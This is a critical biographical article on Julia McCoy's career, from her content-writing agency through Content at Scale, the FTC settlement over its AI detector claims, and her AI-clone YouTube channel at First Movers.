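# Julia McCoy's career from Express Writers and Content at Scale to First Movers

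## Express Writers: building and selling a writing agency, 2011–2021

Julia McCoy is an American entrepreneur and author who founded Express Writers, an agency selling human-written content, in 2011 and sold it in 2021. She then became an executive at Content at Scale, a company whose AI software wrote articles, and in 2024 she started First Movers, which sells AI training and consulting. Most of the published detail comes from McCoy herself, and her accounts are not always consistent.

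Express Writers wrote blog posts, web pages and similar text for businesses that do content marketing, which means attracting customers by publishing useful articles, videos or guides instead of advertisements. For example, a plumber who publishes a good page on frozen pipes may win a customer who ignores adverts. Customers have to find the page first, and most people look on Google, so the agency also sold search engine optimization (SEO), which means writing and structuring web pages so that they rank high in search results.

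### A dollar an article

McCoy (2014) gives the fullest early account in *The Story Behind Express Writers (As We Celebrate 3 Years)*. In late 2010 she was a nursing student working at McDonald's, and she got up at 4:30 a.m. to look for freelance writing work online. Her first articles paid about 50 cents each, and she thought $1.25 was a lot of money. By her account, she wrote 50 articles a day in some weeks, which at $1.25 each comes to $62.50 a day. Mailchimp's later profile, *Trial and Error*, puts her peak at 100 assignments a week, which is more plausible.

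By the spring of 2011, clients were sending her more orders than she could fill. She hired other writers, thought up the name Express Writers in about ten minutes for a company profile on the freelance marketplace oDesk (later part of Upwork), and put up a website in the last week of May. She failed her nursing course that month and decided not to repeat it. For the rest of the first year, she wrote about half the orders herself and gave the others to a team of no more than 8–10 people.

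McCoy earned very little from the subcontracted half. She put her profit at $2–3 an article on 20 articles a week, which comes to $40–60 a week, or $2,080–3,120 a year. A full-time job at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour paid $290 a week. To earn that from subcontracting alone, she would have needed 97 to 145 articles a week.

Her prices must have risen by then, since she could not have made $2 of profit on a $1.25 article. In a 2022 article for The Tilt, a publication for people who run content businesses, McCoy recalled that her first client in 2011 paid around $10 an article. At that price, she earned as much from writing one article herself as from subcontracting three to five. That explains why she kept half the writing, because she could not have paid her bills from the margin on subcontracted work. Subcontracting let her sell more articles than she could write herself.

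The 2014 account also lists the launch costs. She paid a developer in the Philippines $80 for the website, about $7 for the domain, about $3 for the first month's hosting and $75 to register the business name. These add up to $165, and she gave the total as under $170. In *The Entrepreneurial Story*, McCoy (2017) said that she had started with $75 and nothing more. Later profiles repeated that figure. They Got Acquired, a site that covers sales of small companies, wrote that she had $75 in the bank. DigitalMarketer's *Julia McCoy*, a biography from her time as a coach there, says she used her "last $75" to build the agency, as does her profile on Qwoted.

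These versions are just about compatible if she had only $75 one morning and paid the developer with her earnings from the next week's articles. But according to her 2014 account, she was already earning enough in February 2011 to cover rent to her parents, petrol and her phone, and the only $75 it mentions is the registration fee. Most likely, the fee came to be described as her entire starting investment as the story was shortened.

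Accounts also differ on where Express Writers began. They Got Acquired and the agency's present owners say it was Austin, Texas, but McCoy (2021), in *Farewell but Not Goodbye*, her parting letter to clients, writes that she was still living with her parents in Pennsylvania in 2011. She left home the following year and moved to Austin later.

### From job boards to a shop

At first, McCoy found clients through mass outreach, aiming each day to send about 200 emails, post 5–10 advertisements on the classifieds site Craigslist and submit 50 job applications. Craigslist alone brought in about 60% of the first year's clients. In late 2013 she took the agency off the freelance marketplaces, although they still supplied at least a quarter of its clients and income. She had come to think that buyers there wanted cheap, bad work. To replace them, she hired a sales representative to cold-call SEO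 and digital agencies, which could resell the writing to their own customers. She reported that February 2014 was the agency's best month so far.

In ZeroBounce's *Julia McCoy*, a 2019 interview, McCoy said that the agency's own blogging and other content had brought in 99% of its leads "to date". That cannot be true of at least the first three years, given the agency's use of Craigslist, the marketplaces and cold calls. The claim is more plausible for the later business. In *What's New in the Content Shop for 2020*, McCoy (2020) wrote that the agency had published a blog post every week for nine years and ranked on Google for over 23,000 search terms, and that 99% of prospects now came through search.

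The other big change was in how clients bought. At first they ordered by email and McCoy sent them PayPal invoices. Her husband Josh McCoy, who joined in 2012 and ran the technical side, then oversaw the building of the Content Shop, an online store that opened in late 2014. The launch announcement, on the same page as Express Writers' *New Services in the Content Shop*, advertised more than 50 products and compared ordering to shopping on Amazon. Express Writers' *How We Work* describes the process. A client picked a type of text and a quantity, paid, and filled in a form with the details. The agency chose a writer, and a staff editor proofread the draft and checked it for copied text with Copyscape. The client could then ask for up to two free revisions.

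In June 2015, Express Writers announced a membership scheme that gave discounts of up to 20% to clients who deposited and spent at least $1,000 a month (Express Writers, 2015). In the same announcement, the agency introduced quality tests for every writer and editor.

Year after year, McCoy described how hard it was to find writers. Early hires missed deadlines and lost her clients, so she began to test and interview applicants before giving them work. Around 2018 she still chose every writer herself, and Express Writers had added a telephone interview. By January 2020 the agency was going through about 150 applications to find one editor. That month she raised prices by $5–10 on specialist blog posts and by $100 or more on packages, giving the cost of recruiting as one reason. *Express Writers Reviews & Provider Details* on G2, a software and services directory, lists a starting price of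 $95 for 500 words, far more than $1.25 an article.

The first Content Shop had cost a little under $12,000, but clients and the writing team used separate, unconnected systems, so staff had to transfer information by hand. In October 2020 Express Writers replaced both systems with a single platform for clients, managers and writers, which took more than three years and over $200,000 to develop. McCoy, who never took outside investment, paid for it from revenue.

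### Growth, and a bad year

Two more sources cover the agency's size after 2014: the ZeroBounce interview and *Newly Released Guidebook for Freelance Online Writers & Business Owners* (2016), Express Writers' press release for McCoy's first book. All the figures below originate with McCoy or the agency.

| Date | People | Sales | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 8–10 | $50,000 in the first year | McCoy, 2014; McCoy, 2017 |
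| 2012 | 20–30 writers | double 2011 | McCoy, 2014 |
| May 2014 | over 60 writers and editors | | McCoy, 2014 |
| 2016 | more than 70 | just over $650,000 for the year | Express Writers; McCoy, 2017 |
| 2019 | almost 90 | over $100,000 a month; $4.5 million since 2011 | ZeroBounce |
| 2021 | about 100 freelancers | $5 million since 2011 | They Got Acquired |

That is solid growth for a business with no investors, but it is slower than the agency claimed in its 2016 press release, which put growth at more than 200% every year. If "first year" means 2011, going from $50,000 to $650,000 in five years is an average rise of about 67% a year. Doubling every year would have brought the 2016 figure to $1.6 million, and growing 200% every year would have brought it to about $12 million.

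The same release called Express Writers a "multi-million dollar company", which is also hard to reconcile with McCoy's own figures. Annual sales were well under $1 million. Even total sales from 2011 through 2015 would be only about $1.65 million, assuming $50,000 in 2011, the two doublings she described, and, generously, sales in 2014 and 2015 that each matched 2016.

In her farewell letter, McCoy described 2015 and 2016 as frightening years in which income stopped rising, and blamed a scam run from inside the team. In 2017 she said that two trusted managers had been embezzling, and that she fired them and spent five months rebuilding. She told ZeroBounce that they took about $80,000 in small amounts over eight months, and that she and her husband sold their second car to get through the year. The notes to a 2019 podcast by Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, add that the managers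 took client accounts. At 2016's rate of sales, $80,000 is nearly a fifth of eight months' revenue, enough to seriously damage a business with thin margins. Every version of the story is McCoy's, and none gives the managers' side. She also dated the discovery inconsistently, to early 2016 in her 2017 account and to the middle of that year in the farewell letter.

Later biographies usually give the agency a staff of 100. Kalicube, introducing a video interview with McCoy, says that it "employs over 100 people", and her Qwoted profile also has her employing 100 team members. The number is only slightly higher than the one she was giving in 2019, but "employs" is misleading. They Got Acquired reports that the agency had no employees, only a pool of about 100 freelance writers and two full-time contractors who served as the leadership team. McCoy called the team "lean and small" in her farewell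 letter.

### The sale

In early 2021 the agency tried out writing tools built on GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. Large language models are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a request. McCoy's writers kept a few of the tools for outlines and other early steps, and she told clients that AI could help with the work but never replace the writer.

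McCoy sold the agency that September. She had wanted to sell as early as 2017, according to They Got Acquired, but needed a few more years of steady income to reach a seven-figure price. She listed it with the broker Quiet Light and within a week found buyers, the married couple Adam and Alicia Oakley. Adam had worked in marketing and operations for manufacturing and technology companies, and Alicia in teaching, real estate and coaching. McCoy told the site that she wanted less responsibility and more time with her young children. She also refused any deal that would stop her from running Content Hacker, her teaching brand, though the broker and the buyers objected.

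In her article for The Tilt, McCoy gives the sale price as over $1 million in one place and $1.3 million in another. If monthly revenue was still a little over $100,000, the price was roughly one year's revenue. A later biography on marketing consultant Shane Barker's site gives the price as "multiple seven figures", which doesn't match her own figures.

The meaning of the $5 million figure has shifted in a similar way. In the farewell letter, it is the agency's total sales over ten years, and Entrepreneur's author page, *Julia McCoy*, correctly labels it gross revenue. But DigitalMarketer's biography says that she grew the agency "to $5M and sold" it, which most readers would wrongly take to mean annual revenue or the company's value. The figure does not represent her earnings either. When total sales had reached $4.5 million, she told ZeroBounce that she had taken home a very small portion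 of that money.

The revenue total may be too low. McCoy put it at $4.5 million in mid-2019, with over $100,000 coming in each month. Two more years at that rate would add $2.4 million, for a total of about $7 million by the sale. Either the monthly figure describes only good months, or nobody updated the total properly. The client count also looks out of date, since McCoy claimed over 5,000 clients in both May 2017 and September 2021. Both numbers are better read as rounded publicity figures than as accounting records.

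The Oakleys still own the agency. In a July 2026 statement, written partly for AI assistants that might describe the company, Express Writers (2026) names Adam Oakley as president and chief executive and says that people, not AI, write its content. The agency now also sells services to help clients appear in AI search tools' answers. Express Writers' *Meet Our Team* lists Alicia Oakley, the chief operating officer, and seven other people, one of whom joined under McCoy in 2016.

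## Books and teaching on content marketing

While she ran Express Writers, McCoy taught others to do the work the agency sold. She wrote guidebooks and columns, hosted a podcast and a weekly Twitter chat, and sold online courses. From 2019 she did much of this under a separate brand, Content Hacker. The teaching also advertised her businesses, and most claims about how well it worked are her own.

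### The books

McCoy released her first book, *So You Think You Can Write?*, through Amazon in April 2016. Goodreads dates the 190-page Kindle edition to 17 April. McCoy (2016) said in her launch post, also titled *So You Think You Can Write?*, that the book was for business owners who wanted to publish their own content and writers who wanted to earn money online. The book covers seven kinds of online text, from web pages and blogs to journalism and creative writing, and the basics of SEO, with a bonus chapter on finding clients.

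McCoy also hoped the book would give applicants to Express Writers the skills they lacked. She wrote that good writers had become scarce in the previous few months, and that the agency was too busy to train beginners.

McCoy's second book, *Practical Content Strategy & Marketing* (2017), is 366 pages long and began as a six-week course. In *Heidi Cohen Interviews Julia McCoy*, she told Cohen, a marketing blogger, that she had spent about 1,000 hours creating the course that year. She then noticed that she had some 200 pages of video scripts, and spent a month turning them into a book for newcomers to the field. It includes written exercises and guest lessons from other marketers. A second edition came out in July 2021 to accompany a new version of the course.

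McCoy's *Woman Rising* (2020), which her own nonprofit published, is a memoir of growing up in a religious cult, escaping at 21 and building her businesses. She has also announced a post-apocalyptic story, which she was working on in 2016.

*Skip the Degree, Save the Tuition*, by McCoy and Ai Addyson-Zhang, followed in January 2021. It is a careers guide for students, their parents and people who want to change jobs. McCoy advises readers to find something they love, teach themselves a related skill, practise it on real work, and charge more as they improve. The blurb calls the authors "two successful dropouts", although Addyson-Zhang has a doctorate and used to be an assistant professor. More than 40 entrepreneurs contributed their stories, but these are a poor guide to the odds of succeeding without a degree, because people who skipped university and then failed to make a living are unlikely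 to appear in a book like this.

McCoy's *The Content Writer's Handbook* came out after ChatGPT's release, probably in 2023, since its blurb calls her vice-president of marketing at Content at Scale, which she joined early that year. The full title lists blog, email, sales, social media and YouTube copy "with a Touch of Artificial Intelligence". McCoy teaches readers to write each of these themselves first, then shows them how to speed up the work with AI. Owen Hemsath, a video marketing coach, added advice on using ChatGPT for YouTube. The Audible edition has a synthetic narrator.

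That makes at least five books by 2023, but her biographies give other numbers. In 2020, McCoy counted three in *My Third Book, Woman Rising*. A later biography in AbeBooks' listing for her first book gives four, and one from DigitalMarketer, where she began teaching in 2022, gives six. During her time at Content at Scale, the *Handbook* called her an "8x author" and another DigitalMarketer biography called her a "9x author". Her Search Engine Journal biography gives eight, even though it uses her later job title, president.

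None of these biographies names the books included in its total. Some of the increase is real, because she has since published another book, *Fluid*. Counting the second edition of *Practical Content Strategy & Marketing* separately would add one more, and short ebooks or workbooks might explain the rest. AbeBooks now lists 13 titles under her name and Goodreads 19, but such sites often count editions separately and sometimes mix up authors who share a name.

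### The method

The modules of *Practical Content Strategy & Marketing* give the clearest outline of what McCoy taught. Here they are in plain terms, applied to the plumber from the previous section:

1. Decide what the content should achieve for the business. For the plumber, that means bookings, and visitors who never book are worth little.
2. Describe the typical customer, and plan content for each stage between first hearing of the business and buying. Someone with a frozen pipe needs different information from someone comparing quotes for a new bathroom.
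3. Research keywords, the phrases people type into Google, and make a list of those worth writing about.
4. Build up the business's own website, which McCoy calls the "content house", until it has enough good material to be an authority on its subject.
5. Write articles for that site, and guest articles for other people's.
6. Promote the articles, set a budget, plan a publishing calendar and keep old pages up to date.

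The first book covers the individual page, including where to put keywords and how to write the headline and the meta description, a short summary that search engines can show under a link. Tools mentioned on Shane Barker's podcast include BuzzSumo for tracking what people share online, SEMrush and Mangools for keyword research, and a program that scores headlines.

McCoy also took some topics from her audience. She told Cohen that in 2016 people kept asking how she got everything done, so she studied her own productivity and turned the results into a blog post and a podcast episode with 18 tips.

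To publish regularly, McCoy assigned specific tasks to each day. She told ZeroBounce that she spent Mondays researching ideas, without writing anything. On Tuesdays she edited and scheduled the next week's posts and outlined new ones, or recorded a video instead. She was usually three weeks ahead.

In the same interview, ZeroBounce asked why 94% of online content gets no backlinks, a figure from the SEO site Backlinko. Backlinks are links from other websites, which Google treats as a sign that a page is worth reading. McCoy answered that most content isn't good enough. Quality is surely part of the reason, but people also have to see a page before they can link to it, which is presumably why her own course has a module on promotion.

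She measured success mainly in visitors, enquiries and sales. In 2019 she reported 100,000 visitors a month to the agency's site and over $100,000 in monthly revenue, or about $1 a visit. That average doesn't show what any one article earned, because the revenue includes repeat orders from clients who no longer needed Google to find the agency.

McCoy attracted people through search, but she told ZeroBounce that emails could produce as much as 90% of a month's course sales. Her advice to Mailchimp was to stick to one idea per email, keep paragraphs to a single sentence and have everything proofread twice. The advice is sensible, although one of her reasons for it, that people have the attention span of a goldfish, is a myth.

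The main evidence for McCoy's method is the growth of Express Writers, a single company. She partly attributed its early success to how bad most online writing was at the time. Her students were entering a more crowded market and would have needed better work to get the same result.

Most of the independent criticism comes from readers of the first book, which averages about 3.7 out of 5 from 117 ratings on Goodreads. Several reviewers found it a useful introduction for beginners. Others complained that McCoy assumes her readers can already write well and says almost nothing about how to improve a text. A couple also thought she wrote too much about herself. One counted at least 50 pages on her success story, her skills and the history of Google's algorithms, which would be over a quarter of the book. These reviews are fair warnings to a buyer, but they don't show whether the method brings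 in customers.

### The Top 100 list

One of McCoy's rankings comes from a list of the top 100 content marketers that Express Writers published in 2018. *Content Strategy*, the current version of the page, explains how the agency's staff made the list, from keyword to publication.

The agency looked up BuzzSumo's top authors and top influencers for the phrase "content marketing." It merged the two lists and removed accounts that Twitter had suspended, that had nothing to do with the subject, or that hadn't tweeted about it for more than five months. Copywriters then wrote a short biography for each entry, editors proofread them, and a designer made an infographic and a PDF. The agency said the work took 50–70 hours over two and a half months.

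That is a lot of time for one article, but each entry links to a Twitter account, which gave a hundred people and companies with large followings a reason to share it.

An older copy of the ranking, Express Writers' *100 Outstanding Content Marketers (Original Research Report)*, lists McCoy at number 35 and Express Writers at number 43. Her own agency compiled the ranking, and she probably did much of the work herself, since the author writes in the first person about seven years of full-time content marketing. The data came from outside the agency, but the agency decided whom to remove and did not explain how it combined two rankings into one.

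BuzzSumo's score is also narrow. It combines a person's followers, retweets and website strength with a relevance score that the company keeps secret. A high rank means that someone is prominent on Twitter, but it is weak evidence of whether their marketing works.

The list also includes Mark Schaefer, who wrote the foreword to McCoy's second book, in ninth place, and three of the book's guest contributors, including Steve Rayson, a director of BuzzSumo. This overlap shows how closely the people who interviewed, ranked and published one another were connected. It isn't evidence of favouritism, because well-known marketers would probably have made the list anyway.

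The agency has since replaced McCoy at number 35 with Wil Reynolds, founder of the marketing company Seer Interactive. It has also replaced number 47, which was @ContentHackers, an account connected with a book by Garrett Moon of the software company CoSchedule. My best guess is that the account was mixed up with McCoy's Content Hacker brand.

 The page still presents itself as the 2018 ranking, but it no longer matches the original results.

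McCoy's biographies usually claim a higher place than 35th, her position on the 2018 list. ZeroBounce, Search Engine Journal and PR Daily all put her in the top 30 worldwide, and the blurb for her second book ranks her 33rd in 2016. In *The Great Shift*, podcast host John Jantsch introduced her as one of the top 10 content marketers to follow in 2023. None of these sources names the compiler of the ranking. The "top 30" claim can't come from the 2018 list, and without a named compiler it is weak evidence of her standing.

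### From free advice to Content Hacker

McCoy's columns for Search Engine Journal covered subjects such as humour, content fatigue and changes at Google. Some came close to a sales pitch, such as one that considered whether businesses would get more expert content by outsourcing it, a service her agency offered. She argued in a different column that machines could never produce emotional, inspiring content.

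In January 2016, McCoy started #ContentWritingChat, a weekly discussion on Twitter, and in March she started *The Write Podcast*. She reported that the podcast reached iTunes' New & Noteworthy section within 36 hours, which suggests early interest but not a lasting audience. Podchaser lists guests such as the copywriter Joanna Wiebe and the marketer Sujan Patel, who could bring their own followers to the show.

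McCoy and Express Writers used each project to promote the others. McCoy read the first chapter of her new book in the podcast's tenth episode, and Express Writers promoted the podcast in the book's press release. It is hard to tell how many clients this brought in. McCoy credited the agency's leads mainly to blog posts that ranked in search, and less to guest articles and other formats, so the books and podcast probably helped her reputation more than the agency's sales.

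By 2019 that reputation was mostly tied to the agency. McCoy told ZeroBounce that she had books, a podcast and speaking engagements but no real personal brand, so in June she launched Content Hacker, which brought together her guides, interviews, books and courses. She also took on two or three consulting clients a month, each paying a minimum of $4,000 a month for at least three months. Each client therefore brought in at least $12,000, while the agency had to sell many blog posts to earn as much.

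Because Content Hacker was a separate brand, McCoy could sell Express Writers in 2021 and keep teaching. According to AbeBooks' listing for her first book, she taught over 500 marketers in the Content Hacker Academy. By the time DigitalMarketer wrote its first biography of her, she had moved beyond content marketing and was teaching "creative entrepreneurs" how to build a business that could run without them. She sold Content Hacker in August 2023, after joining Content at Scale.

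## From rejecting AI writing to running Content at Scale, 2021–2024

McCoy spent years telling writers that software would not replace them, and in early 2023 she joined Content at Scale. She now says she saw the change coming and sold Express Writers in time, but what she wrote and said back then gives little support to that account.

### Early views on writing software

In her 2015 Search Engine Journal column, *Human vs. the Machine*, McCoy tried an article spinner, a program that rewrites an existing article by swapping in synonyms. It changed "spread virally" to "disperse virally", and some of its other sentences made no sense. The spinner was a poor test of her claim that machines could never write with emotion, because spinners don't compose anything.

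By November 2017, she was more impressed by writing software. Steve Rayson of BuzzSumo had told her that big publishers already used it to write articles, and McCoy (2017) looked into it for the Content Marketing Institute in *How much will the evolving landscape of AI impact content creation?* With one program, Wordsmith, a person wrote a template and the software filled it in from a table of data. This worked for routine reports, and the Associated Press used Wordsmith to produce 3,700 company earnings stories a quarter. A rival called Quill reportedly cost $70,000 a year for up to 100,000 stories of one type, or 70 cents each at full use. McCoy called one Wordsmith sample "darn good copy for a bot" and thought marketers could use such tools for data-heavy work.

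In *The Future of SEO & Content*, a Search Engine Journal article from about September 2018, McCoy quoted Pulizzi's forecast that software would generate most content within 10 years, and that within 20, people would wonder why they had wasted so much time creating it. She disagreed. She had tested Articoolo, a generator that charged $19 for ten articles, and it gave her gobbledygook. She wrote, four years before ChatGPT came out, that software might eventually replace human writers but that it "could take hundreds of years".

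In a 2026 podcast interview with Povolni, *Julia McCoy / Founder. Ai Leader. World’s First 100K YouTube AI Clone*, McCoy said that Pulizzi had commented on one of her articles in 2017 that all human writing would be gone by 2020. She took a screenshot and set out to prove him wrong. This is almost certainly the forecast she quoted in 2018, because the closing words are nearly the same. But Pulizzi said "the majority" of content, and his deadline was 2027 or 2028. A 2020 deadline would have made him wrong, but his actual deadline was still about five years away when ChatGPT appeared.

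McCoy also told Povolni that in 2017 she thought AI was "all garbage". That fairly summarizes her 2018 article, but not the one she wrote in November 2017.

In her farewell letter of September 2021, McCoy called Pulizzi her hero but disagreed with him again. She had tried the GPT-3 tools and still wrote that bots would never keep up with the research, detail and style clients wanted.

### Did she sell because of AI?

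Povolni read out an introduction saying that McCoy sold the agency after "predicting AI's disruption of the industry years before it happened". McCoy told him that her "Claude copywriter", meaning Anthropic's AI model Claude, had written all of it. She was more careful later in the interview, saying that she was still dismissing AI in public in 2021, but that GPT looked different from the earlier tools and her gut told her to sell while she could.

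In her farewell letter, McCoy gave other reasons. She wanted more time with her family, was expecting a second child in March 2022, and planned to teach part-time and write more books, including a fiction trilogy.

The letter is better evidence of what she told clients than of what she believed. She was introducing them to the agency's new owners and could hardly say that the service was about to become obsolete. She may well have had doubts that she left out.

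Her behaviour after the sale is harder to reconcile with the later story. By late 2022 she had no agency clients to reassure, yet she was still telling audiences that AI was garbage. She taught content marketers, which gave her some reason to defend human writing. But if AI had led her to sell her company a year earlier, she would more likely have been warning her students about it.

McCoy already wanted to sell in 2017, the year she says she set out to prove Pulizzi wrong. AI therefore can't explain why she first wanted to sell, though it may have affected when she did.

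The two accounts also disagree about how hard the agency was to run. In 2026, McCoy recalled people asking why she would sell a business that made a million a year while she did "almost nothing". In the letter, she wrote that she hadn't had a true day offline in ten years and often filled gaps at weekends. Exhaustion and a baby on the way would have been reason enough to sell, even without a forecast about AI. Most likely AI was one worry among several and became the main reason in her telling after ChatGPT made the sale look well timed.

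### Joining Content at Scale

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. McCoy told Jantsch in late 2023 that it had disappointed her because it did no live research, cited no sources and wrote without depth. Soon after its release, she said on a DigitalMarketer stage that AI was garbage.

In January 2023 she looked for a tool that could replace her as a writer. According to her PR Daily biography, she reviewed more than 10 and questioned their founders before she found Content at Scale. She told Povolni in 2026 that she had opposed ChatGPT for six months, which would put the discovery in about June. January is the better date because she gave it within the year and it leaves time for the promotions that followed.

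Justin McGill, the company's founder, had built a seven-figure SEO and digital marketing agency. He told DDIY, a site that interviews entrepreneurs, that he began developing the software in the summer of 2021. He wanted to type in a keyword and get a complete article optimized for search. The software launched in the first week of September 2022, almost three months before ChatGPT.

McCoy asked McGill how he dealt with inaccurate content, and liked his answers. According to her Qwoted profile, she wrote him a marketing plan in a weekend and he hired her the next week. She joked to Jantsch that she had joined "the dark side" before it could take her job. She started as vice-president of marketing, and about three months later she asked McGill to make her president, arguing that she was already doing so much. He agreed. By late 2023 she was also a partner in the company, which had bought Content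 Hacker from her that August.

The product appealed to her because it copied her own way of working. She told Jantsch that a user entered a keyword or uploaded a recording of someone talking about the subject. A crawler searched the web for current facts, and three large language models used them to write the article. About five minutes later, the user had around 2,000 words with headings, links and a list of sources, and the editing screen showed an SEO score. McCoy recommended that a person then edit the article, and said writers would have to learn to direct the AI by choosing its topics and guiding its research.

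McCoy had become very optimistic about the quality of AI writing. Jantsch said even good human writers only got his posts about 80% right, because they couldn't fully match his tone. McCoy agreed and claimed that AI trained on a client's earlier writing could match the client's style with 90–95% accuracy, but she didn't say how this was measured.

She also said, based on one case, that AI was sometimes 25 times cheaper. At Express Writers' listed starting price of $95 for 500 words, 2,000 words would cost $380, and a twenty-fifth of that is about $15. That wouldn't pay for much of the human editing she recommended. Elsewhere in the interview she said that AI could cut the work of creating content by up to 80%, or fivefold. That is much easier to believe if someone still has to check the facts.

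In late 2023, McCoy said the company had just over 2,000 users. A later biography on Shane Barker's site says the system she led had over 10,000 users and produced 50 million words a month, the equivalent of 25,000 articles of 2,000 words. Her biography for Povolni's podcast says Express Writers completed over 60,000 projects, so the software would have matched the agency's whole output in about two and a half months. These are her own publicity figures, and the 10,000 may include people who had stopped using the product.

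### "Undetectable" and "no hallucinations"

Content at Scale's marketing promised more than McCoy did in the interview. The company's 2024 press release, *Content at Scale is Now BrandWell* (MarTech Series), calls the product the "first undetectable writer". It also promises "no hallucinations" (invented facts) and near-perfect articles "without any human intervention".

McCoy had given Jantsch a good explanation of why the software should produce fewer false statements than ChatGPT did in its early months. A language model that relies only on its training data can generate plausible but false statements, and supplying it with current web pages makes this less likely. But it can still misinterpret a page or repeat an error in it. The claim of "no hallucinations" was therefore unreasonable, although "fewer hallucinations" would have been fair. A company that believed its software never hallucinated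 would have had little reason to recommend human editing.

"Undetectable" meant that readers and detection software would take the text for human writing. The company also sold its own detector, which highlighted "robotic" sentences in red or orange. A $49-a-month subscription added suggested rewrites. The company's ads warned that search engines and professors might penalize text that a detector flagged, and by April 2024 they said the paid version could make AI text undetectable. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* points out that the company was selling both detection and a way around it.

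The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, challenged the company's claims about the detector in its *Complaint* against Workado, the legal name of the business behind Content at Scale and BrandWell. Workado had advertised 98% accuracy and said it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays. According to the FTC, Workado hadn't trained the detector at all, but had used a free model that students in Norway made for an undergraduate thesis. The students had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% accuracy figure came from tests on academic text.

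Most of Workado's customers were checking marketing copy. On non-academic text, the students' best overall accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written samples. Workado had not run its own tests on the kind of text its customers submitted.

The detector's 74.5% accuracy was far below 98%, but the FTC's publicity made the results sound worse than they were. Its April 2025 press release gives 53% as the detector's accuracy on general text and quotes an official who said it did no better than a coin toss. But 53.2% is only the share of AI text that the detector caught. If that figure and the 74.5% come from one test with equal amounts of human and AI text, the detector was right about roughly 96% of the human samples, while a coin toss would have been right about half.

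These numbers also undermine the claim that the content was "undetectable". A detector that misses 47% of AI text will pass nearly half of all unedited AI articles, so a pass from Workado's own tool proved very little. OpenAI reported that its own detector caught only 26% of AI-written text, and withdrew it in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. Plenty of AI writing went undetected in those years, whichever product wrote it, but it might not stay undetected as detectors improved.

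Hiding the use of AI was mostly irrelevant to search rankings. Google said in February 2023 that it would reward good content however it was produced, but that using automation mainly to manipulate rankings broke its spam rules. In March 2024 it added a rule against "scaled content abuse", which means publishing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help readers. The rule applies whether people or software wrote the pages, so a site full of useless articles broke it even if they all read as human.

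McCoy advised Jantsch to answer every question a customer might have about a subject, which could take hundreds of posts, and to use AI to write them faster. She also told users to research their topics and avoid covering the same one twice. Done with care, this could satisfy Google. Customers who took "without any human intervention" literally were at risk, and the company was still advertising with that phrase after the March 2024 rule.

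The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about its detectors without reliable evidence. It also requires the company to email subscribers about the settlement and send compliance reports to the agency. The order includes no fine, and Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

The adverts in the case ran from at least November 2022, shortly before McCoy joined, until June 2024. She was head of marketing or president for most of that time. But the FTC acted only against the company, and its complaint doesn't name any executive or identify who wrote the adverts.

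### BrandWell and her exit

Content at Scale changed its name to BrandWell between 22 April 2024, when the FTC captured a page under the old name, and 27 August, when the company issued a press release under the new one. The long article writer became RankWell, with added keyword research and automatic publishing to WordPress and Shopify. A second product, WriteWell, wrote short pieces such as LinkedIn posts and included the "undetectable" rewriter. McGill said the company was going "beyond content marketing" and would help customers find the traffic and subscribers that other marketing tools only managed.

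In the August release, BrandWell (2024) announced that it had bought Content Pace, a tool for planning articles and managing the people who worked on them. The release lists McCoy as president and media contact. She left within the next four months, since she had started First Movers before the end of the year.

She says this happened because ordinary AI models had caught up. She told Povolni that combining several models had worked well early on, when no single one wrote well enough. By 2024 she thought the company was sticking with an obsolete idea, because customers would not keep paying $200 for software when a $20-a-month subscription to a model like Claude gave them better writing. She and McGill "totally knocked heads", she said, and she was out. The break was expensive for her family, who had moved to Arizona and "banked everything" on the partnership.

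The argument is strong for the writing itself, because BrandWell depended on language models, and each improvement in them made what it added less valuable. It is weaker for the other features, because a chatbot subscription didn't come with a system for planning, linking and publishing hundreds of articles. McGill also seems to have seen some of the problem, since he was already moving the company away from selling only articles. His statements in the two 2024 announcements, both published before McCoy left, are about the products, so the only account of the quarrel is hers.

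The company is still trading, although McCoy told Povolni that it is "nowhere now". Its business has changed. G2 describes BrandWell as a suite for sales and marketing teams, built around an AI agent called AIMEE that writes content, finds possible customers and contacts them. TopAI.tools' *What is brandwell.ai?* lists a plan at $899 a month with 100 articles, and says that the software also identifies companies researching a customer's competitors. RankWell is still part of the package. The shift fits McCoy's view that AI articles alone would stop being worth much, but neither listing includes sales or customer numbers to show whether McGill's new plan is working.

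## First Movers: the AI clone, the business and her forecasts, since 2024

McCoy started First Movers in November 2024, after her break with Content at Scale's founder. The company teaches business owners to use AI and builds AI systems for them. Her husband Josh, who ran the technical side of Express Writers, is its chief executive. First Movers promotes both services through McCoy's YouTube channel, where an AI clone of her called Dr. McCoy presents AI news. The clone is a synthetic video likeness that speaks in her synthesized voice from scripts she has not recorded.

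### How the clone makes a video

McCoy described the process to Povolni in early 2026. She picks a subject from the news and gives it to a Claude project, a workspace she has loaded with her most popular past content. Claude writes the script, she makes a few edits, and after that she doesn't touch the video.

A producer then feeds the script to two programs, HeyGen for the face and ElevenLabs for the voice. The producer also has to check the pronunciation of words like "perfect", which is stressed differently as a verb and as an adjective. Stock footage and effects come next. Cutaway shots of McCoy can also be synthetic. The team uses Google's Veo to generate a still of her in an interview studio, then animates it with Kling.

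To create the voice, she uploaded two hours of her audiobooks. HeyGen says in a customer story on its website that she spent more than 25 hours refining the training data. She wanted clean sound, the same microphone throughout and no jump cuts.

The work still takes several people. McCoy began with one producer in the Philippines and had five by early 2026. She said they made 15–30 videos a week, including courses and recorded talks. About eight of those go on her channel, according to *@juliamccoy* (2026), a profile by CreatorDB, which tracks online creators.

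First Movers nevertheless advertised "100% AI-automated marketing" in the title of an early-2026 livestream. McCoy told Povolni that people who think the channel is automated are wrong. According to Video Highlight's *How We Hit $1.2M in 11 Months with 100% AI-Automated Marketing*, a machine-made summary of the livestream, her team warned that automated editing or publishing could cost a channel its advertising income.

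McCoy says she discloses the clone in all 300-plus videos that use it. That is good practice, but it doesn't show who wrote the words. Prentice, a regular viewer, quoted the channel's description of itself as a "100% AI clone, humanly-run channel" and still couldn't tell whether AI generated all or only some of the content.

She also argues that viewers now get her best thinking, because she can consider the news instead of rushing to film it. This is an exaggeration, given that Claude drafts the scripts. To a typical video, she contributes the choice of subject, a light edit and the older material that Claude imitates.

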